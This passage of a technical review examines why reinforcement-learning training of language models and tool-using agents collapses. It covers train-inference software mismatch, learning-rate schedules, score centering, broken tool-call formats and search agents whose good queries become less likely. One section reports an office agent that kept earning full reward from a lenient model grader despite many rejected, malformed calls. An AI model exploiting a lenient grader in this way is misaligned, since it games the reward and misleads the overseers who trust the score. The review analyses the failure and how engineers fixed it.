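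vLLM and Fireworks AI report similar comparisons. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model earned less reward over 100 steps when the two programs used different kernels. In Fireworks AI's *frontier lab training infrastructure as a service*, a GLM model's reward on a number puzzle fell from about 0.9 to under 0.2 around step 20. By then, clipping and importance sampling were discarding about 45% of the tokens in every batch. Fireworks sells the matched software it recommends, so its result carries less weight than the others.

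Matching the software does not always produce a visible benefit. Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, trained a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on maths with and without matched software and saw no meaningful difference in reward over 50 steps. The 30-billion-parameter VeXact comparison diverged only after step 280, so 50 steps is too few to count against the causal account. For the same reason, an engineer cannot tell from a brief test whether a long run needs matching.

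The cost of matching has also fallen. Jiang measured an overhead of 25%, compared with the 2.4-fold slowdown that Lu reported.

### Smaller updates also prevent the collapse

*Beyond Precision* (February 2026), which shares several authors with ByteDance's original account, argues that the disagreement is a problem of optimisation as well as arithmetic. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems, using each batch of rollouts for a single update. Accuracy collapsed around step 300 (steps 350 to 400 in an earlier version of the paper), just as the disagreement rose sharply. The number formats and kernels had not changed, so the rise must have come from changes in the weights and the text they produced.

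The gradient norm also rose. The team interpreted the rise as noise because they expected the useful part of the gradient to shrink as the model learned the training problems. This is an inference, because the norm does not separate the useful part from the noise.

The team then cut the learning rate from one millionth to one ten-millionth. The disagreement stayed low and the collapse did not occur. The paper explains this with a lower bound on the expected improvement from one update. For a small learning rate η, it is approximately

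η‖g‖² + η(g · b) − ½Lη²(V + ‖b‖²)

Here g is the true gradient, b is the consistent error in the computed gradient, V is the random noise, and L measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Cutting η tenfold reduces the useful progress in the first term tenfold but the penalty in the last term a hundredfold.

The middle term shrinks only tenfold. If the consistent error points away from the true gradient, it cancels the same share of the progress at any learning rate. Lowering the learning rate therefore protects well against noise but less well against bias, and software disagreement produces both.

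### The surge in response length

Keeping the learning rate low throughout would waste the early part of training, when large updates are still safe. The team therefore used response length to decide when to start lowering the rate. Around step 110, the 4-billion-parameter model's responses quickly grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. An 8-billion-parameter model had a similar surge around step 90.

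Longer responses give the disagreement more room to accumulate. If the two programs' next-token distributions differ by at most Δ (in total variation distance), the distributions of the text so far can differ by up to 2tΔ after t tokens. Summing over a response of T tokens gives

‖computed gradient − correct gradient‖ ≤ 2BΔT²

where B is the largest gradient that any single token can produce. Tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. It is only an upper limit, so the actual error may grow much more slowly.

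The paper's measure of disagreement also depends on response length, because it sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response before comparing the programs. It would rise with longer responses even if the disagreement per token stayed the same. But response length cannot fully explain the increase at step 300, because the surge in length came almost 200 steps earlier.

Once the surge occurs, the resulting schedule sets a decay interval of about 1.8 times the surge's step number. It then halves the learning rate after each interval until the rate reaches a tenth of its initial value.

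| Model | Length surge | Halving period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | step 110 | 125 steps | stable |
| 4 billion | step 110 | 204 steps | stable, slightly better |
| 4 billion | step 110 | 250 steps | later collapse |
| 8 billion | step 90 | 160 steps | best result |
| 8 billion | step 90 | 204 steps | accuracy declined on AIME 2024 |

The factor of 1.8 was fitted to these two models and still needs testing on a third. Response length does seem a better guide than the number of passes through the data. When the team trained on only a quarter of the problems, the run collapsed slightly later than with the full set, even though it had repeated each problem far more often.

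The schedule also helped where other remedies fell short. Most of the importance-sampling methods the team tried only delayed the collapse, which was then more complete than in the uncorrected run. Capping the weights of individual tokens was the exception. Masking tokens failed on its own, but training was stable once the team added the schedule. Using FP16 usually reduces the disagreement, but a run with it collapsed in much the same way as before, and the schedule stabilised that too.

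### Do the two findings conflict?

Removing the software disagreement eliminates some collapses in the VeXact experiments, but the learning-rate experiments show that a collapse can also disappear while the disagreement remains. Both results are possible if the disagreement introduces an error that training then amplifies.

Suppose an error in the policy grows by 3% with every update. After 300 updates it is about 7,000 times larger. Removing the software disagreement removes the initial error, so there is nothing to amplify. Reducing the growth to 0.3% per update leaves the error in place, but after 300 updates it is only about 2.5 times larger.

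The same arithmetic shows why a remedy that seems to work may only delay the collapse. If the error grows by 0.3% per update, it reaches the 7,000-fold level after about 3,000 updates. The earlier version of *Beyond Precision* reports that shrinking the updates kept the disagreement low until nearly step 3,000. If the learning rate halved every 204 steps, the rates over 3,000 steps add up to about 600 steps at the full rate, roughly twice what the constant-rate run had completed when it collapsed. In that case, shrinking the updates did more than slow the run down.

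The FP16 run is harder to explain by numerical error alone, because a smaller initial error should at least have delayed the collapse. Repeating the run with exactly matched software would show whether the remaining disagreement caused the collapse. If the matched run also collapsed, something else must have destabilised it, and the learning-rate schedule would be addressing a more general problem.

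### Why a small bias can feed on itself

A further question is why reinforcement learning is so sensitive to differences that supervised training tolerates. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, published in September, split the average update at each token into two parts:

average update = (average reward) · s̄ + covariance(reward, s)

As before, s is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled token more probable, and s̄ is its average over the tokens the engine would sample. The covariance contains the information about which tokens led to reward. The other term, which Marek and Ryabinin call drift, is zero when the two programs agree. When they disagree and the average reward is positive, drift pulls the training policy toward the engine's version of it.

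In supervised training, the target is fixed. If a training policy gives a token a probability of 0.100 and its teacher gives it 0.110, the policy moves to 0.110 and stops. In reinforcement learning, the engine then receives the new weights and adds its own error again. If the engine's probability for this token is always 10% too high, the target moves to 0.121, and after ten rounds in which the policy fully matches the target, the token's probability is 0.26. Real updates close only part of the gap each time, but the error still accumulates.

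GRPO's subtraction of the group average reduces the drift but doesn't remove it, because the expected advantage is still positive halfway through a promising solution and negative after a serious mistake. The drift is toward the engine in the first case and away from it in the second.

Marek and Ryabinin's remedy, score centering, subtracts s̄ from every update and changes nothing else. They tested it on a 0.6-billion-parameter model by adding a fixed random error to the engine's weights. With capped importance weights, training stayed stable at the smallest error but collapsed around step 180 at the next and around step 40 at the largest. Only the versions with score centering avoided collapse at the largest error. Training collapsed earlier when the error was larger, which would be hard to explain if the disagreement were merely a symptom.

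They also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on maths while storing the engine's numbers at progressively lower precision. The table gives training accuracy.

| Engine precision | No correction | Capped weights | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58%, stable | similar | similar |
| As above, with a 4-bit cache | collapses within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit cache | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

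The uncorrected run in the first row stayed stable for 800 steps, while the VeXact team's ordinary run with a closely related model degraded after 280. Response length is a likely reason. Marek and Ryabinin limited responses to 1,024 tokens, a twentieth of the limit in the VeXact experiment, which makes the T² bound 400 times lower. The optimiser and batch size also differed, so length may not fully explain the difference.

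### Limits of the general remedies

In a June 2026 paper, Liang and colleagues tested the learning-rate remedy under a larger disagreement, using 8-bit numbers only in the engine. Qwen3-4B's average score was slightly higher with learning-rate decay (65.7%) than without it (64.4%), but its performance still degraded later in training. One would expect this if a lower rate suppresses noise better than it suppresses bias.

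Their alternative evaluates each update after copying it to the engine. If J is the expected reward, π the framework's policy and μ the engine's, the real improvement from step k to step k+1 is

J(μₖ₊₁) − J(μₖ) = [J(μₖ₊₁) − J(πₖ₊₁)] + [J(πₖ₊₁) − J(μₖ)]

Ordinary training targets the framework's gain and ignores the first bracket, which is what the policy gains or loses when it moves to the engine. Liang and colleagues estimate that bracket from fresh rollouts and restore the policy's previous weights if the estimate is too low. Combined with capped importance weights, this check kept training stable and raised the average score to 66.7%.

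Liang and colleagues also compared their test with a rule that rejected updates at random, a control that earlier filtering experiments lacked. They did so because discarding updates could prevent a collapse simply by slowing the policy down, as the *RAGEN* filters may have done. The choice of updates to reject mattered more than the number rejected. The random rule rejected 67.0% of updates and the run still collapsed, while their test rejected 53.5% and the run stayed stable.

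However, a correction can itself ruin a run. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school maths. The smallest averaged 28.9% on five benchmarks before training and 31.0% after uncorrected training, so the disagreement did not cause a collapse in that model. Capping token weights at 2 gave 31.4%, but a cap of 1.13 reduced the average to 8.9%, and raising very small weights reduced it to 6.0%.

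They explain why a fixed cap is awkward with an exact formula for a token's importance weight k:

k − 1 = (1 − p)(exp(ε) − 1)

Here p is the framework's probability for the token and ε is the gap between the two programs in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Because of the factor 1 − p, a tight fixed cap mainly affects unlikely tokens. Yu and colleagues limit ε instead, which makes the cap looser for unlikely tokens and tighter for likely ones. Their method raised the average to 34.8%, although IcePop's simpler rule reached 34.2%.

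Their measurements also help explain the hundredfold gaps that rounding alone could not produce. In a dense model, the errors in the output scores stayed close to zero, as expected from rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most errors were also small, but a few were very large, and these became more common as the two programs chose different experts in more layers.

None of the matched comparisons involved an agent that used tools. Matched arithmetic would not be enough for agents, because the trainer must also evaluate exactly the tokens that the engine received and generated (LMSYS, 2026).

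*Regularized Score Centering* (November 2026), a follow-up, found that score centering worked on maths with a dense model but had problems on Crafter, a survival game in which the model acts over many turns. It could also degrade as rollouts became more stale, because removing the drift does not correct for which situations the older policy visited. In a long agent task, those situations determine much of what the policy learns from.

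## Tool-calling agents whose output format broke down

An agent can act only if the surrounding software can parse its tool calls, which must follow an exact syntax. One missing marker can stop a sensible call from running. An agent that stops following this syntax during training scores zero, regardless of how well it could otherwise do the task.

In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this failure on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a user makes a series of requests and the agent answers them by calling tools, such as a file system or a flight-booking service. The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on 300 tasks. A hundred were ordinary, a hundred lacked a tool the agent needed, and in the other hundred the user left out a necessary detail. The team used tasks with very long contexts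 only for testing. A rollout received a reward of 1 if it made the necessary calls and left the simulated systems in the correct state, and 0 otherwise.

### Control tokens and four kinds of output

A model's vocabulary contains words, word pieces and control tokens, which the surrounding software reads as instructions. One control token opens a tool call, another closes it, and another ends the model's turn. The software looks for a call between the opening and closing tokens, runs it and returns the result.

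Hao and colleagues sorted the models' outputs into four states. In the examples below, words in capitals stand for control tokens.

| State | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy tool call | matching markers around a valid call | OPEN CALL {"name": "search", "arguments": {}} CLOSE CALL END TURN |
| Healthy response | ordinary text without tool markers | The answer can be derived by first querying the database END TURN |
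| Polluted | stray or unmatched markers in the text | The result is OPEN CALL END TURN |
| Collapsed | markers with no content | OPEN CALL END TURN |

Early in the Qwen2.5 run, the model kept tool calls separate from ordinary replies. Stray markers then began to appear in its replies, and eventually, in most turns, the model opened a tool call and immediately ended the turn. The reward dropped suddenly, and the KL divergence rose sharply and stayed high. Replies with stray markers appeared before the complete collapse, and an engineer could count them with a simple parser.

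Hao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning raised the probability of control tokens so much that the model produced them in the wrong places. This is plausible because these tokens occur in almost every turn. If a successful rollout contains ten calls, the update reinforces the opening marker ten times, along with whatever else the agent wrote.

*ParaVT* (2026), which trained a video-analysis agent, offers some indirect support. The usual opening marker for a tool call is a single token in the agent's vocabulary. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on a substitute made of several tokens, it wrote the substitute in 1.8% of rollouts and the original marker in 5.4%. A version fine-tuned on the original marker used some tool marker in 14.4% of rollouts. Single tokens may be easier to reinforce, but the model also knew the original marker from its earlier training.

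The evidence from the Qwen2.5 run consists of counts of each kind of output. These counts show that misplaced markers became more common, but not that their rising probability caused the reward to fall. Repeating the run with control tokens excluded from the update would test whether it did.

The reward may also have allowed empty turns to spread. In two-thirds of the training tasks, a tool or a detail is missing at some point, and the agent should make no call then. The reward depends on the calls and the final state of the systems, not on the wording of the replies. An empty turn at that point could therefore go unpenalized if the agent completed the task later, and the update would then reinforce the empty turn.

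### What supervised examples changed

Both models lost most of their ability when trained with GRPO alone. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, of the final checkpoints on BFCL-V3. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) here means training on the benchmark's correct solutions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GRPO alone | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| SFT alone | 16.75 | 20.0 |
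| SFT, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with one correct solution per group | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with hints for some attempts | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| GRPO interleaved with SFT on failed tasks | 20.0 | 23.25 |
| GRPO interleaved with SFT on failed tasks and written analyses | 25.75 | 19.5 |

These final scores do not show how far each run climbed before it fell. In *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, directly on 400 tasks. Its success on the same benchmark improved by only 10% before the run collapsed, within 70 steps. These runs are therefore better evidence of how a format breaks than of how an agent loses a high score.

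The models also had few successes to learn from at first. At a success rate of 3.5%, only about a quarter of groups of eight attempts contain a success.

The interleaved methods address this shortage. After a period of GRPO, the software collects the tasks on which every attempt failed and trains the model to imitate correct solutions to those tasks. GRPO then resumes for a longer period. Hao and colleagues adapted this schedule from *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025), which found that reinforcement learning works better on easier questions and supervised training works better on the hardest ones.

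In the version with written analyses, GPT-5-mini also examines the agent's mistakes and describes similar situations, including the correct tool calls. The smaller model then trains on these texts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information supplied by the stronger model.

Interleaving prevented the collapse in both models, but the benefit of the reinforcement learning is less certain. Qwen2.5 scored 25.75% with interleaving, clearly better than its 16.75% with SFT alone. Qwen3 scored 23.25%, compared with 20.0% for SFT alone, which is not a clear improvement because a score near 20% on about 400 test tasks has a standard error of about two points. Qwen3's interleaved schedule also had only 200 reinforcement-learning steps, compared with the standard 300 for plain GRPO, so some of its apparent stability could come from stopping sooner.

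Giving GRPO a correct solution during each update worked much less well. Each group contained seven of the agent's own attempts and the correct solution as the eighth rollout, so it provided a signal even when all seven attempts failed. The Qwen2.5 run still ended at 1.5%, so a lack of successful examples was not the only problem.

These updates had a mismatch like the ones between generation and training software. The model did not write the inserted solution and might have given it a very low probability, but the importance ratio was calculated as if the model had written it. With hints, the model generated text with the hint in its context, but the training software calculated the update without it. In both cases, the KL divergence rose much higher than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

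Learning rates may also have contributed. The separate supervised stages used a rate ten times that of GRPO, while correct solutions mixed into GRPO had to be trained at its lower rate. In a test with interleaved training, the higher rate improved every score.

### Why supervised training first helped only one model

Supervised training before GRPO stabilised Qwen2.5, although GRPO then added only half a point. Qwen3 initially did better with supervised training than without it, but later collapsed to zero.

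Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen3's reasoning mode. The model normally writes its reasoning between two markers before it answers. To switch this off during GRPO, the team inserted an empty pair of markers before each action. The supervised examples had no such pair, so the model had learned to make calls in a slightly different context. A comparison of training rewards with and without the markers supported this explanation.

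The software also removed the empty markers before calculating the gradient, so it updated the model in a different context from the one that had produced the text. The direct GRPO run had the same mismatch, which may have contributed to its collapse. The mismatch cannot have caused the collapse alone, because the interleaved Qwen3 runs remained stable.

A model of this size can also improve under reinforcement learning without a supervised stage first. In *EnvFactory* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B trained this way rose from 16.75% to 18.33% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, and the 4-billion-parameter version rose from 33.5% to 41.38%. The training environments and rewards differed from those of Hao and colleagues, so it is unclear from this comparison why these runs were stable.

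### Does the skill survive?

If a collapsed agent has lost only its output format, it should still be able to choose the right tool when it writes its calls differently. Hao and colleagues tested this on ACEBench, a tool-use benchmark introduced by Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025). For basic tasks, the ACEBench evaluator parses the agent's call and compares the function and arguments with a reference answer.

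The team ran the final Qwen2.5 checkpoints in both the Qwen format from training, with its control tokens, and ACEBench's own format. EvalScope, an evaluation library, shows the ACEBench format as a plain-text list such as `[ApiName(key1='value1')]`. The tools were new to the agent in both cases. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Training | Plain-text format | Training format |
|---|---|---|
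| None | 26.0 | 31.6 |
| GRPO alone | 24.75 | 0.0 |
| SFT alone | 0.0 | 24.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| GRPO with one correct solution per group | 25.75 | 23.2 |
| GRPO interleaved with SFT on failed tasks | 8.75 | 21.6 |
| GRPO interleaved with SFT on failed tasks and written analyses | 12.0 | 25.8 |

The collapsed GRPO model did almost as well as the untrained model in the plain-text format but scored zero in the training format. The same weights produced both results, so the model could still select a function and fill in its arguments after the collapse. The zero score recurred after training on a different set of tasks, which also shows that the fault lay in the weights.

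The surviving skill is quite basic, though. On ACEBench's multi-turn tasks, the untrained and collapsed models both scored 0.0% in the plain-text format, and the untrained model scored only 2.5% in the Qwen format. These scores are too low to show whether the ability to carry out a long sequence of calls, which the training was meant to improve, survived.

The test also doesn't show that the agent kept anything it had learned from reinforcement learning. The agent scored slightly below the untrained model, so it may have kept only the skill it had before training, in a context that training had barely affected. Comparing checkpoints from before and after the collapse on BFCL-V3, both in the plain-text format, would answer this more directly.

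The plain-text test also changed the instructions around the call, so the control tokens may not be the only cause of the result. One could keep the original instructions, supply the opening marker and the start of a valid call, and see whether the collapsed model finishes the call correctly.

The supervised model showed the opposite pattern, scoring 24.1% in the training format and zero in plain text. The zero reflected its dependence on the training syntax rather than a collapse. Interleaved training reduced this dependence but did not remove it. A remedy can therefore protect the training score and still leave the agent less adaptable than before.

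Not every failed run broke the format in general. GRPO with one correct solution per group scored only 1.5% on BFCL-V3 but 23.2% on ACEBench in the same Qwen format. That model could still write valid calls for simple tasks, so a general format breakdown does not explain its failure on BFCL-V3.

### When every attempt earns the same penalty

A broken format is especially hard to repair when every attempt in a group has it. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) reports this in a Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct agent that answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. The agent had up to three turns to read documents through tool calls and give its answer between two answer tags. It received a reward of −2 if a tag was missing or broken, or if it answered without reading anything. Otherwise, the reward was the F1 score, which measures word overlap between its answer and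 the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table compares ordinary GRPO with CIGPO, the method that Dou designed to prevent the collapse. Each result comes from 1,000 test questions.

| Step | GRPO violations | GRPO F1 | CIGPO violations | CIGPO F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1% | 0.252 | 59.1% | 0.252 |
| 50 | 21.1% | 0.430 | 31.5% | 0.429 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.033 | 4.4% | 0.432 |
| 150 | 100% | 0.000 | 6.6% | 0.471 |
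| 200 | 100% | 0.000 | 12.3% | 0.518 |

The GRPO agent's output format broke down in stages. At step 100, the agent still read documents in 96.2% of its attempts, but only 11.8% of attempts contained an answer. By step 150, it no longer read anything and produced garbled text in several writing systems.

The training log shows that every rollout at step 200 earned exactly −2. This left the advantages and the policy-gradient loss at zero, so training did not recover.

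Dou calls this an optimisation deadlock and treats it as the root cause of the collapse. It seems a better explanation for the agent's failure to recover than for the collapse itself. Dou used groups of two attempts, so at the step-50 violation rate of 21.1%, both attempts would break the format in about 4% of pairs and exactly one would in about 33%. In the latter pairs, the update penalises the faulty attempt, so the agent still had a substantial signal to correct its format. Violations nevertheless rose to 90.5% over the next 50 steps.

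By step 100, about 82% of pairs would have contained two violations, and the deadlock was close to complete. With eight attempts per group and the same violation rate, all eight would have been violations in about 45% of groups, so the model could have learned from more of the groups.

Small groups may also have helped trigger the collapse, because they make the updates very noisy. In a group of two, any difference in reward gives the better attempt an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as a perfect answer and a broken one.

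Once the advantages were zero, the policy gradient disappeared, but the KL penalty and entropy term still updated the agent. The KL penalty should have pulled it back toward a model that followed the format in 41% of its attempts. The entropy term may have contributed to the garbled text, and repeating the run without that term would show whether it did.

### Rewarding the documents an agent reads

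CIGPO adds a reward for each turn in which the agent reads a document. A frozen copy of the original model, p_ref, estimates the probability of the correct answer before and after the new evidence. If q is the question, y the correct answer and e₁ to e_t the documents read so far, the reward for turn t is

log p_ref(y | q, e₁ … e_t) − log p_ref(y | q, e₁ … e_{t−1})

If a document raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 20%, for example, the reward is log 20, or about 3.0. The training software normalises these rewards separately from the final F1 scores and gives them more weight as training continues. So two attempts that both end in a broken answer can still receive different updates for the documents they read.

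This should help prevent the deadlock, but it could not easily free a run that had already reached it. The agent with garbled output read no documents, so all its attempts would again have earned the same reward.

The added reward does not measure whether the final answer follows the format. Rollouts with format violations gained an average of 2.97 from their reading, compared with 2.10 for well-formed rollouts with wrong answers and 4.06 for correct rollouts. The reward therefore favours useful evidence. It probably also helps keep the syntax of the reading calls valid, because the agent needs a valid call to get a document, but it affects the answer tags less directly.

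The CIGPO run was far more stable than the GRPO run, but over the last 100 steps its violations rose from 4.4% to 12.3% and its exact matches fell from 24.2% to 15.0%. Dou ran each method once and did not test the parts of CIGPO separately. In preliminary runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods were unstable.

### Stopping at the first malformed call

An agent can also stop formatting its tool calls correctly because broken calls still earn rewards. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this in a 27-billion-parameter agent trained on office tasks, such as handling email and calendars, alongside coding and terminal work. Another language model helped grade the office tasks and was too lenient about invalid calls. At step 93, one rollout earned the full reward even though the parser had rejected 90 calls over 144 turns. Two steps later, every office rollout in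 the batch contained rejected calls, which affected 94.3% of turns.

The team went back to earlier checkpoints and added safeguards one after another:

- From step 70, each format error cost 0.1 points, and the grader gave credit only for calls that had worked. The run deteriorated again at step 146.
- From step 130, the agent had at most 50 turns instead of 150, and half as much text. The run collapsed at step 187.
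- From step 170, the first malformed call ended the rollout with a reward of zero. Training then remained stable to step 270.

The last run stayed stable for 100 steps, while the previous two lasted 76 and 57 steps after their restarts. This suggests that ending the rollout at once helps, but the earlier safeguards were still active, and the team did not repeat the restart from step 170 without the new rule. A mild penalty can fail because an agent that completes the task after several broken calls may still score higher than one that writes clean calls but fails the task.

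This agent's tool use broke down under a lenient grader, and it broke down again in a later experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They started two runs from the same checkpoint, with 256 rollouts per update. In one run, every update mixed all four kinds of task, and the office reward stayed stable. In the other, each update covered only one kind. In that run, entropy peaked at step 16 and then dropped sharply, and the office reward reached zero at step 25 as tool calls failed. Three updates on other tasks came between office updates, so the office rollouts could come from a policy that had since changed considerably. The team thinks these stale rollouts destabilised the run.

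*DualSQL* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) combines strict checks with a more selective penalty. It trains one model to find the relevant parts of a database and then write a query in SQL, the standard database language. In early experiments, the model misused format tokens, repeated itself endlessly and made invalid calls. Discarding rollouts with extreme importance ratios did not prevent this.

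The team then added three guardrails:

- **Format check.** Each turn must contain some reasoning and either a valid tool call or one final answer. The agent may not repeat an identical call, and text after the answer may not make up more than half of the turn.
- **Cutoff.** The rollout ends at the first violation, so the agent cannot recover and earn a reward for a broken attempt.
- **Loss masking.** The update uses only the faulty turn and ignores the turns before it, because a penalty on the whole rollout could also discourage sound tool calls.

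*SimpleTIR* discards any rollout that contains a void turn. Like loss masking, this filter protects the valid turns, but it also keeps the agent from learning anything from the broken one. Loss masking still makes the mistake less likely.

The reward also gives 0.1, before any length penalty, to a well-formed rollout with a wrong query, and zero to a malformed one. Even when no rollout in a group solves the task, the agent can therefore learn to prefer valid syntax, provided at least one rollout has it. With DualSQL's groups of 16, about 80% of groups would contain a valid rollout even at a violation rate of 90.5%.

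Chen and colleagues compared training with and without the guardrails, using the same importance-ratio filter in both runs. Without the guardrails, accuracy collapsed before training converged, but with them it kept improving. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with the guardrails reached 71.1% on a standard set of database questions, compared with 60.9% for the original model. The experiment removed all three guardrails together, so it does not show which one mattered most.

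Lu and colleagues instead taught the agent the output format before training it on the task. In their first training stage, the reward is the share of turns with the correct format plus the share of tool calls with valid arguments. An agent that makes no calls receives no reward, which rules out the empty turns that came to dominate the Qwen2.5 run. The agent moves on to real tasks only once its validation accuracy has levelled off and its gradient norm is stable.

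## Search agents: when training makes correct tool calls less likely

An agent can search well and still get the answer wrong. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so when the answer is wrong, training also penalizes the search that preceded it. Several studies trace the collapse of search agents to this shared penalty.

Most of them start from Search-R1, a method for training a language model to use a search engine while it answers a question. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model reasons, writes a query between two search markers and receives a few passages. It can repeat this several times before it answers. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. As with other tool output, the training software leaves the retrieved passages out of the loss.

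Jin and colleagues trained agents with both PPO and GRPO. Under GRPO, the reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO stayed stable. PPO's critic may help because it estimates the chance of success at each point in a rollout. If that estimate rises when a search finds the right passage, a later mistake lowers the advantage only of the tokens that follow.

PPO is not always the safer choice, though. In *ReSeek* (2025), PPO search agents often collapsed abruptly, with reward and entropy falling together, while GRPO stayed stable. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found GRPO unstable and plain REINFORCE more stable.

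Published scores can hide these failures. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) stopped runs when the reward collapsed and reported scores from the last checkpoint before the collapse.

### How a wrong answer weakens a good search

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the Search-R1 collapses to lazy likelihood displacement. The term comes from *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), where it means that the probability of a correct answer falls, or barely rises, after training that should have raised it.

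In two rollouts, for example, the agent was asked who won the 2015 National Rugby League grand final. It sent almost the same query and retrieved the same articles in both, but answered "North Queensland Cowboys" in the first and "North Queensland" in the second. Only the first answer matched the reference, so GRPO reinforced the search in the first rollout and penalised it in the second.

If the two rollouts had been identical up to the answer, with advantages of +1 and −1, their effects on the query's probability would have cancelled. The query becomes less likely only if the failed rollout lowers its probability more than the successful one raises it. Deng and colleagues show that this can happen when the model gave the failed rollout a low probability and its internal representations of the two rollouts are similar.

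A simplified version makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the query is a single token and the model has only one alternative to it. Let p be the query's probability in the successful rollout and q its probability in the failed one, where the preceding reasoning was worded differently. Let c be the similarity of the model's internal states at those two points, with 1 meaning identical. One update then changes the log-probability of the query in the successful rollout by an amount proportional to

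2(1 − p) · [ (1 − p) − c(1 − q) ]

The first term in the brackets comes from the success and the second from the failure.

| p (successful rollout) | q (failed rollout) | c | Relative change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.17 |

When the model is confident of the query in both rollouts, the probability of the successful search barely rises. When it is less confident of the query in the failed rollout, the successful search becomes less likely. The last row shows a later update, after both probabilities have fallen, and the drop is about two and a half times as large. Deng and colleagues call this feedback, in which lower probabilities lead to larger drops, the LLD death spiral.

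Search results help start this drop in likelihood. They are unfamiliar text to the models, which gave lower probabilities to their own responses as the number of searches grew. Some failed rollouts were also very long. When asked about the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, one agent wrote a long passage of near-random words before its first search. A rollout like that adds hundreds of improbable tokens to the update, each with a negative advantage.

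### Reward rises while confidence falls

Deng and colleagues divide a typical run into three phases:

- **Stagnation.** The reward rises, but the likelihood of correct rollouts barely changes.
- **Steady decay.** From about step 60 to step 120, that likelihood falls slowly. The reward keeps rising and the gradient norm stays stable.
- **Acceleration.** After step 120, the likelihood drops sharply and the gradient norm surges. The reward starts to fall before the gradient explodes.

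Likelihood therefore fell long before reward did, but a falling likelihood does not necessarily mean the agent is getting worse. The average negative log-probability of a model's own outputs is its entropy, so the likelihood curve is largely the entropy curve inverted. An agent that learns ten good ways to phrase a query must give each a lower probability than it would give a single phrasing. This may be why reward could keep rising during the second phase.

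Deng and colleagues got stronger evidence by testing single updates. They took the first 50 training questions, generated eight rollouts for each and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect rollouts. For each question, they reset the weights, applied one GRPO update and measured how the probability of the correct rollouts changed. Between steps 120 and 140, that probability fell for more than half of the questions. The test shows that GRPO updates lowered the likelihood of correct rollouts, but not that the lower likelihood caused the collapse.

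The team also counted a failed rollout's first search as good if it retrieved the same documents as a successful rollout. The share of failed rollouts that began with a good search rose to about 60% by step 140. Around step 110, the model's first action, usually the query, became less likely than its second. Response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed, so longer rollouts or extra searching cannot explain the decline.

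Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent, 43.97% of the penalised intermediate steps retrieved only documents that successful rollouts had also retrieved. Both measures are proxies, since successful rollouts can also retrieve useless documents.

### Protecting successful rollouts

Deng and colleagues' remedy, LLDS, penalises drops in the likelihood of rollouts with a positive or zero advantage. For each token, the software calculates

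Δ = log π_old − log π_now

which is positive if the token has become less likely since the policy generated it. If the sum of Δ over a turn is positive, the software adds up the positive values in that turn and multiplies them by a strength λ to obtain the penalty. A turn that has become more likely overall incurs no penalty, even if some of its tokens have become less likely.

The penalty's effect depended on its strength, λ. A 3-billion-parameter agent collapsed around step 200 without the penalty and around step 220 with λ = 0.01, but was still stable at step 500 with λ = 0.2. Across four Qwen2.5 models, training with ordinary GRPO always collapsed within 300 steps, and the penalty prevented this every time. The table gives average exact-match scores, in percent, on seven question sets.

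| Model | GRPO, best checkpoint before collapse | PPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 31.2 | 30.3 | 36.0 |
| 3B instruct | 33.6 | 32.5 | 44.1 |
| 7B base | 35.0 | 43.1 | 48.0 |
| 7B instruct | 39.6 | 38.5 | 48.3 |

The 3B base agent searched only once per question, with or without the penalty. When Deng and colleagues relaxed the penalty on answer tokens, the agent searched more than twice per question and its score rose to 44.0%. The GRPO and PPO figures come from Jin and colleagues' paper rather than from new runs, and *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* could not fully reproduce the scores reported for Search-R1. The prevented collapses are therefore more reliable evidence than the exact score gains.

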